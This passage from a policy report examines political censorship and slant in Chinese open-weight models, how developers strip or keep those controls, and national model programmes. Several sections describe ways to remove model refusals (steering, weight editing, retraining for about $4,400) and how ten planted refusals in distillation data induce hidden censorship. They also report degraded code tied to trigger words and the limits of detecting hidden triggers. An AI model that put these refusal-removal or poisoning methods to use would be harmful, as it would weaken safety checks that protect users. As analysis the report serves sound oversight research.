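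CEIAS tested the Estonian finding on a larger scale. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer from 0 (it stuck to the country in question) to 3 (it barely mentioned the country and read like official Chinese rhetoric). For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party.

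In English, just under 10% of the answers (551 of 5,760, excluding Taiwan) scored 2 or 3. Answers about human rights, political opposition or the international order often received these scores, while those about food or geography did not. Whether the country was friendly to China made little difference. The table gives the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
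| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | about 14% | about 14% |

All four models handled Taiwan differently from other topics. Of their 160 answers about it, 81% contained substantial Communist Party framing. Qwen did worst, though it was fairly steady on other topics. Its answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

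These figures are for models accessed through OpenRouter, where some hosts may add instructions or use altered versions. CEIAS asked each question only once per language and did not have a full panel of people check Claude's scores. Part of the language gap may also be unrelated to Chinese developers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives figures for American models from the study by Waight and colleagues: Claude Opus's answer in Chinese was the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84%. However, a preference for one answer over another can be slight, whereas a score of 2 or 3 means that China has displaced the country the user asked about.

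The language of the question also mattered in an EU-funded audit of answers about the war in Ukraine by Policy Genome, a non-profit organisation. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) put seven questions tied to Russian propaganda to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice. One was whether the Bucha massacre was staged, according to Euronews (2026). DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but CEPA reports that several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result would still be a concern for Estonia, where a large minority speaks Russian.

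China's content rules don't obviously require a chatbot to repeat Russian claims. DeepSeek may have learned them from Russian web text. Chupilkin found a similar pattern in American models, whose answers were less firmly pro-Ukraine in Russian than in Ukrainian.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main finding concerned programming tasks with no political content. The company tested R1 on 50 of these tasks and varied the system prompt by adding details about the customer, such as that it was a bank or a hospital, and sometimes a politically charged phrase, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". None of these additions was relevant to the code. R1 attempted each task five times with each of 121 combinations of additions, producing 30,250 answers. A second AI model rated each answer for security flaws, and it agreed with a human expert on whether code was vulnerable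 in 91% of 85 cases.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no added phrases, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is about eight percentage points, or a little over 40%, which the company rounds up to "almost 50%".

Chance probably inflated the Tibet figure somewhat. Each combination had only 250 answers, so chance could easily move its rate by five points, and a result picked out of 121 because it is striking will tend to be one inflated by chance. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Errors by the AI judge would matter only if they were more common when these words appeared.

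CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this made its work worse in general when those names came up. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. A more mundane possibility is that R1's training data included little good code alongside these words, or that the words interfered with the coding task. Researchers can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. They would need to compare R1 before and after its political training, and only DeepSeek is likely to have both versions.

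CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but less severe ones. Whatever the cause, an organisation that works with Uyghurs or Tibetans would benefit from having a person check such code.

### Tests of the newest models

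Two recent CAISI reports included no political tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dealt with hacking.

The best evidence on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 comes from *InfoOps Bench* by Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), a benchmark from a company that tracks state propaganda. They asked models, in English, to write social media posts based on 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Each claim came in four wordings. The table shows how often the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

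| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. These blocks made up roughly a third of the model's failures. A government that ran the weights domestically would avoid the filter, but the model would probably still refuse some of these requests.

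GLM 5.2's result suggests that a Chinese company can publish a model that writes fairly freely about China, at least in English. The model may do worse in Mandarin, which Quelle and colleagues did not test. Its predecessor, GLM-5, also did well in English in the CEIAS test but did badly in Mandarin.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at what kind of political help the models refuse. They wrote requests for lawful, peaceful activities and changed only the cities and the name of the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a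 Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it referred the user to official channels.

The models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern among China's human censors, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests that merely criticised a government.

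The 24% matters more to dependent countries than the 86%. A Chinese model might refuse to help a trade union in Ghana with a lawful petition, even though the union has no interest in Chinese politics. The American models in the experiment refused none of the requests about a foreign democracy.

However, American models refused 23% of the requests about China. Osmonbekov describes a similar result from Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi and none about Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Some of the caution in Chinese models may therefore have the same cause as in American ones,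 such as safety training that treats illegal activity as harmful wherever the user lives, but this could hardly explain a gap of 62 points.

Counting refusals also misses some of the political control. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers evaded the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images. Its raters therefore judged separately whether a model had refused and whether it had avoided, replaced or invented the main subject.

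### The testers' interests and repeated results

Several of these testers had something to gain from finding problems in Chinese models. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said its DeepSeek report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign AI in every other country, so his warning applies to them too. An intelligence service's job is to find threats, and CrowdStrike sells protection against them. Pan and Xu disclose that they own shares in American technology companies, though they say this did not influence their work.

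Such interests probably affect summaries of the results more than the measurements. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who wants limits on Chinese models, says CAISI has found party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking don't fit that claim. The model scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English.

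The best-supported finding by far is that Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Chinese politics. Separate groups have reached it with different questions, models and scoring, and the studies of annual reports and Wikipedia found it by accident. The Estonian claim about answers on other countries' affairs has one large follow-up, from CEIAS. It found the same behaviour in Kimi and DeepSeek, but in English it found much less of it in Qwen and GLM. Policy Genome's result for DeepSeek in Russian still rests on its seven questions.

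CrowdStrike's result is the most widely repeated of these findings and the least well supported. CEIAS and Just Security both repeat the increase of up to 50%, but neither reran the test. CrowdStrike published its list of phrases and R1's weights are public, so a university with enough computing power could test the result with its own coding tasks. Nobody outside Moonshot can do the same for the 20 questions that Kimi refused on Moonshot's service, because the company can change the service's filter at any time.

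## Running Chinese open-weight models after changing them

A government that runs a Chinese model on its own machines avoids the supplier's filters, but the political controls in the weights remain. Because it has the weights, it can try to change them. Developers who have tried this since 2025 have been much more successful at removing refusals than at removing subtler kinds of slant.

### What each kind of change alters

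Further training changes a model most deeply, because the holder alters the weights themselves by repeating the supplier's post-training with different aims. This can work with little training data, because the model often already contains the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models still contained facts that they had learned to withhold. Training them to be honest about unrelated subjects made their answers on the sensitive ones more truthful.

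Changing a model is harder when it lacks the relevant facts. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that a model trained on state-censored text may be less likely to reflect banned views. Whoever adapts the model would then have to supply the missing material, and would need to know enough about China to notice that it was missing.

In distillation, the new model (the student) keeps its own starting weights and most of the values in them. It learns mainly the content of the answers it gets from the older model (the teacher). If those answers are all about accounting, the student will probably learn accounting and little else.

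New standing instructions do not change a model's weights. They can greatly change its answers, as they did with Grok, but only while they are in place, and refusals the model learned in training may override them.

The documents a model looks up can also change its answers substantially. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a China Media Project study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in two forms. The downloadable version, without internet access, kept closely to Beijing's line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and used sources such as Human Rights Watch, although a filter cut off other answers. The searches probably explain the difference, so a developer who connected the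 model to different sources might get different answers.

Another method, called steering, adjusts the model's internal calculations while it writes an answer, pushing them away from a pattern associated with refusing. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports that this removed most refusals on politically sensitive subjects from a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and that it also worked on a model with 4 billion. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) reports that a different version of steering failed on a small Qwen3 model that had not been through post-training. None of 30 settings produced a correct answer to any of five test questions.

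*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from similar work on DeepSeek's R1 that the model's censorship is not permanent, but that there is no neutral model underneath it.

### Perplexity's retrained version of R1

The best-known attempt to remove Chinese controls came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. In 2025 it released a retrained version of R1 called R1-1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

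Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776, a modified version of R1, on 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 had refused or had answered with a stock official statement. They had removed prompts that American models flagged as harmful, so the remaining refusals and stock answers were specific to R1. R1-1776 refused none of the prompts and gave no stock statements, and it kept R1's scores on reasoning benchmarks.

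R1-1776's answers may have been less accurate, however. Naseh and colleagues had also found a way to get the original R1 to answer most of these prompts, and they asked two AI judges which model's answers were more factual. One judge preferred the original R1's answers 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one example, the first judge faulted R1-1776 for calling the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. These comparisons don't show how many answers were wrong, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. But training a model always to answer could plausibly make it more likely to invent details where its knowledge is limited.

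R1-1776 also reflects Perplexity's own choices about values. Perplexity decided which 300 topics counted as censored and what a good answer to each looked like. A Malaysian ministry that adopted the model would replace some of a Chinese company's decisions with an American company's.

### Two studies of derived models

Colville and colleagues' results were much less encouraging. They tested models from ten companies, including original Chinese models and models that others had built on them. All of them showed some "guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for shaping public opinion, which includes emphasizing flattering points as well as staying silent. None of the attempts at retraining or "de-censoring" they examined had removed it entirely.

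Abeja, a Japanese company that has received 100 million yen in government grants to develop AI models, built one of the derived models from Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one of its answers was in Chinese. It listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one reply it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud that was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The model acknowledged that Japan holds the Senkaku islands when a question used only their Japanese name, but it claimed they had belonged to China since ancient times when the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

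Another was NurAI, an assistant for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that the Malaysian company Zetrix built on DeepSeek's V3. The testers asked it in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", and it gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China.

CTGT, a company in San Francisco, got the opposite result. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported that CTGT had distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model. When asked about camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence they existed, while the new model said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

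CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, gave more detail in an online post (cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*). The student was GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and CTGT trained it only on finance problems. CTGT then compared the models on 152 pairs of questions, each about a Chinese subject and a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the one in Soviet Ukraine. The gap between a model's scores on the Chinese questions and on their counterparts separates censorship about China from general caution. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's gap was about 45 points out of 100, while every student's gap was within one point of that of the American model it started from.

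| | Colville and colleagues | CTGT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights of the derived models | Chinese in the cases described | American |
| What the Chinese model supplied | The weights | Answers to finance problems |
| Questions | Open questions in several languages, asked three times where an answer was in doubt | 152 matched pairs |
| Scoring | Researchers read the answers for official rhetoric and selective emphasis | Four AI models gave scores, which closely matched a sample of 96 human ones |
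| Result | No model completely free of guidance | No measurable transfer of censorship |

The starting weights explain most of the disagreement. GPT-OSS answered freely before CTGT's experiment, so it had no censorship to remove, and Albergotti's headline overstates the result. CTGT tested whether DeepSeek's censorship would spread to it through answers on unrelated topics. Earlier research had shown that a student model can pick up a teacher model's habits even from lists of numbers, but mainly when both started from the same weights. Gorlla therefore expected the result, and plans to repeat the test with a Chinese student model such as Qwen, which would be closer to Abeja's situation.

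The subject of the training data matters too. In their own distillation experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. When the added answers all used the same refusal, ten were enough to produce a censorship rate of 98.5%. The model's scores in mathematics and science barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. CTGT's finance data contained no sensitive Chinese subjects, but a company that distilled a Chinese model on general questions would have to search for a few dozen censored answers among thousands.

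Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining gap between the findings. DeepSeek has distilled R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen or Meta's Llama, and Naseh and colleagues found that these censored no more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. Yet Colville and colleagues judged that most of the models they tested from Bespoke Labs, a Californian company that also built on Qwen and DeepSeek, remained in line with Chinese guidance. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock statements, so an answer that listed China's achievements at length and gave the criticism one line would have passed their test. Colville and colleagues looked for this kind of slant. They also set a stricter standard, because a single slanted answer is enough to stop a model being "completely free" of guidance, whereas an average over many questions can hide that answer.

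Language may be part of the explanation, since NurAI and Abeja's model both gave different answers depending on the language or even the place name used. Neither account of CTGT's work gives results by language. The subjects of the test questions explain little, because both teams asked about the Uyghurs and other well-known sensitive topics.

NurAI is also a poor test of whether a developer can remove the political controls, because Zetrix may not have wanted to. DeepSeek's staff helped to build the model, and Zetrix runs an AI centre with a company owned by the Guangxi provincial government. Abeja mainly wanted to improve its model's Japanese. The Zetrix and Abeja models show that the controls survive ordinary adaptation, which is what most governments and companies do with an open model. R1-1776 is better evidence of what developers can achieve when they try hard to remove the controls,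 at least for outright refusals in English.

CTGT sells distilled models, so it gains if customers worry less about such models, though it told Albergotti that the ones it sells do not use Chinese models. It has published its questions, controls and code. Anyone could use them to compare Abeja's model with the original Qwen2.5 and measure how much Abeja's training changed the model.

### Side effects of removing controls

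A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen and its refusal to help with a crime share a similar internal pattern. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes a method that removes this pattern from the weights and then needs light retraining to repair any damage. Removing the pattern can weaken refusals that a government wants to keep. More selective methods do better. García-Ferrero and colleagues report that their steered model still refused harmful requests on a standard safety test and lost little general ability.

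Developers can also add new political controls. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. In English, it gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. DeepSeek-based models from Indian companies refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. For these governments, control over a model's values may mean keeping its refusals but applying them to different topics.

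Compressing a retrained model to fit on cheaper machines can change it again. Colville and colleagues cite cases in which Chinese controls reappeared after compression. A ministry should therefore test the exact copy it will run, since the version the developer tested may behave differently.

Even careful testing cannot rule out behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions. Few testers would have thought to try NurAI's misplaced apostrophe, for example. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* found another kind of instability in a Qwen3 model that had not been post-trained. On Tiananmen, the model strongly favoured the factual statement when the wording was neutral, but favoured the alternative about as strongly when the wording was most provocative.

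If a tester asks *n* random questions and finds no bad answers, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean answers, the rate could still be one in 1,000, so a service that handled 80,000 conversations a day could produce 80 bad answers daily. The formula also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones. That assumption fails if the bad behaviour depends on a rare word or on a deliberate trigger that the tester doesn't know.

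The same limits apply to American models. They are a reason to restrict what any model can do without a person checking, but not evidence that a particular model contains a backdoor. Albergotti reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of hidden security backdoors in Chinese models.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The fullest public account of companies running Chinese open-weight models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The committees obtained documents and briefings from the short-term rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

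Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb trained further for the task, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried out models from at least six Chinese companies. It had put 25 families of Chinese models into use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace.

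Anysphere used a model from Moonshot as the base for Composer 2, which it sells under its own name as part of Cursor. The company disclosed this only after an outside developer had worked it out, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts. A programmer in Nairobi who used Composer 2 depended on both the United States and China, probably without knowing it. American law governed access to the product, and a Chinese company had trained the underlying model.

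These companies adapted the models for customer service and programming. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny mentions any attempt to remove political controls, and Airbnb may have seen little need for one, since refund disputes rarely involve Chinese politics. Testing how the assistant handles bookings in Taipei would still be worthwhile, because Qwen did badly on questions about Taiwan in CEIAS's tests.

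The committees' evidence about use is strong because it comes from the companies themselves, but the evidence about hidden behaviour is second-hand. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, the effect CrowdStrike had reported for R1. They infer from this research that the models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any model in use is harmful. Neither news account describes a Chinese model misbehaving at any of the three companies.

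The chairmen, both Republicans, had also reached part of their conclusion in advance. When they opened the inquiry in April, they wrote that companies using such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The final report cites Chinese military tenders for some of the same model families. The tenders show that the Chinese army finds the models useful, but not how a copy behaves on Airbnb's servers.

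The committees did accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

The committees report that testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's (Z.ai's) newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. They present this as a danger because criminals could do the same to a model that is good at hacking. It also suggests that a small government could easily afford to change what a Chinese model refuses. Changing the model's emphasis or knowledge would probably cost more, because somebody has to write and check the better answers.

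### Computing power and the next release

Holding the weights is of little use without machines to run them. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of planning problems that used DeepSeek's models, reports that V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Even if a developer compresses each parameter to half a byte, Flash takes up about 142 gigabytes and Pro about 800. Chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are common, and Flash needs at least two of them and Pro at least ten, before counting the memory for users' conversations. The models use only a small part of their parameters for each word, which makes them faster, but all of them must still be loaded.

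Training a model further usually takes more machines than running it, as well as people who can judge its answers. Colville and colleagues suggest that European developers use the EU's AI Factories, which offer free computing power, to retrain Chinese models thoroughly and find out which methods work best. A country without such a programme would have to rent machines, often from an American cloud company, or buy chips that may need a US export licence.

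A ministry also has to repeat the work for each new model. It can reuse its training examples and test questions, but it must retrain the new weights and test them again, and the new model may have different controls. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

Chinese developers might also stop giving their best models away. The House committees claim that the "monetization phase has begun", citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Goldman Sachs expected in July that Chinese laboratories could start charging cloud platforms to host their open models, as Dina (2026) reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. These companies have a motive to charge, because the long-term viability of their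 business strategies is uncertain, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Licences aimed at large companies and cloud platforms might not affect a ministry that ran its own copy, but many smaller countries would have to rent the model from a platform that passed on the cost.

Evidence that the Chinese government will cut off access to the models is weaker. The committees mention reports that it has considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced ones. In July, analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation might soon change because the models were catching up with the best American ones and their security risks were growing. Colville and colleagues had earlier called a reversal "unthinkable" after President Xi Jinping promised more open-source cooperation.

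Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes a position between the two. In a July speech, Xi encouraged openness in one of his four points and called for security and control in the next. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them, and notes that companies have kept releasing open models in the meantime. A dependent country has little influence over that decision, but it can download each useful model while it is available.

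How much a country would lose if the releases stopped depends on the task. On a narrow task, an older model with good training can compete with a newer one. After CTGT trained GPT-OSS further on finance, using the model's own corrected reasoning, the model scored 83.6% on a test of financial problems with a limit on answer length. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 scored 81.9% under the same limit, though it reached 89.9% with more room to reason.

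The best American open-weight model, the obvious replacement for a Chinese one, ranked only tenth in the independent comparison that the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. American decisions could also slow the progress of Chinese models. In September 2026 three US security agencies reported that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, using fake accounts and intermediaries to collect the answers. If distillation helped the Chinese models improve as much as the committees believe, and American companies manage to stop it, the next free Chinese model may arrive later or be weaker.

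## National models in South Korea, Switzerland and Singapore

A country that trains its own model can decide from the start what the model learns, and doesn't have to wait for the next free release from China. South Korea, Switzerland and Singapore have built national models in very different ways. South Korea pays companies to compete at training large models from scratch. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a smaller model and published everything that went into it. Singapore takes open weights from foreign companies and trains them further on South-East Asian languages. This saves a lot of work, but the resulting models keep most of what the foreign developer put into them.

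### South Korea's contest

The South Korean programme began in June 2025 and, according to Digital Today, aims to end the country's dependence on others in technology, culture and economic security. The cultural aim is partly a response to GPT-4's answer on Dokdo, which conflicted with Seoul's position. Yew and colleagues write that Korean developers wanted models that reflect "national historical truths rather than imported equivocations", and see a similar motive behind Taiwan's efforts. A model built for that purpose would presumably call Dokdo Korean in every language. The government would welcome this, but a student who wanted to understand Japan's claim might learn more from GPT-4.

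The South Korean government set up a knockout contest, which Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe in detail in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August 2025 the government picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and to support those two through 2027. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

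Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million, which is very small by the standards of American AI companies. In the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver, and lent it to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly to pay Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. All the teams shared this material, along with some government records. In return, the teams must publish their models as open source.

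### The "from scratch" ruling

On 15 January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced the results of the first round. It had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen with their weights unchanged. Encoders are separate networks that turn pictures and sound into numbers a language model can process.

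Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, explained the rule at a briefing reported in full in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. A team must begin with initialised weights, which contain no learned knowledge, and develop the rest through its own training. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* adds that a team using an open-source component must clear the component's weights completely and retrain it on data the team acquired itself. Korean companies may therefore copy a foreign model's published design, such as the number and arrangement of its layers, but not its trained weights. Ryu encouraged the use of open source, but said that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

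Naver had not broken any licence, and Ryu did not suggest that it had. The company answered that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the system. The ministry replied that this explanation came too late to count. Kan and colleagues partly side with Naver because they think the government settled what teams could borrow only after the teams had submitted their models. Ryu maintained that the guidelines had included examples and that Naver had never asked. Upstage and SK Telecom also faced criticism, for how they had credited earlier work. The experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical one, and both companies stayed in the contest. Ryu promised more detailed rules, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team has done itself.

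According to Bizhankook, Naver failed a requirement to be free from external control or interference. If that was the concern, the encoders were a fairly small danger. Naver had its own copy of them, so Alibaba could not withdraw or alter them remotely. Encoders also don't write answers. The language model, which Naver had trained itself, would have answered a question about Dokdo or Tiananmen. A slanted encoder might at worst have made the system poor at recognising certain pictures.

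The ruling makes more sense as a test of ability. If the next Chinese version comes with a restrictive licence or never appears, a team that has trained every part of its model can rebuild any of them, while a team that has only connected foreign parts would have to learn how under pressure. The ministry was also guarding against a larger problem than Naver's. If the contest had allowed borrowed encoders, it might next have had to consider borrowed language models, which can bring political controls, as Abeja's Qwen-based model did.

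A model trained from initialised weights can still pick up foreign influences from its training text, part of which developers now often use other models to write. Ryu's explanation covered the origin of the weights but did not mention text generated by foreign models.

### Korean models in late 2026

The ministry gave the vacant place to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff. All four teams published new models in July, and the ministry judged them in August. International and Korean benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts' opinions for 35 and user tests for 25. The table shows the ministry's scores, from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026), and each model's result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international comparison, from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

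| Team and model | International index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that its model ranked tenth in the world on the international index, higher than any other from outside the United States and China. Ryu said that the model had done less well on usability and practical application. Motif objected to the decision without success.

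Ryu also said that no single category had been decisive, as quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026), but the published scores suggest that the user tests were. Without them, Motif would have had 51.7 points, almost level with Upstage's 51.8, and LG would have come last with 50.1. Kan and colleagues criticise these tests because the users knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous names. They also report hearing that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That would be an odd reason to eliminate Motif, because it had to publish its model anyway. Kan and colleagues warn that losing state support may now push the company to leave the country.

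None of the three remaining teams came close to the 95% target on this index. Motif's 47 was only the tenth-best score, so the leading model scored at least 47. Upstage therefore reached at most 79% of the leader's score (37 of 47), and LG at most 66%. The ministry did say that the gap had narrowed since the first round, but making the models larger has not been enough to close it. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*), yet it scored below two start-up models that Kan and colleagues describe as less than half the size of the big companies' models.

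By autumn the science ministry was reportedly considering whether to hold the contest's last round. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said in August that the contest's evaluation system lagged behind global standards. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, first shown in April, had changed the competition. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected this explanation. He pointed out that American and Chinese models had already been improving when the contest began, and said that a strategy had been lacking.

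In October the ministry settled on two programmes. The first continues the contest, with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and Bae now says it aims to come closer to the open-weight models that people use globally. The ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The second is a new project, starting in March, to build an independent model that can compete with the leading Chinese open ones. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in it, about ten times the contest's budget, and participating companies must match the sum. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of the state's money, or 83%, is for 10,000 of the newest processors from Nvidia, an American company, and the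 other 800 billion is for training data.

### Apertus and its charter

Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They wanted to show that public institutions can openly train a useful model, so that others need not depend on a few companies. The first version appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the team trained it from scratch on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The training text contained 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages.

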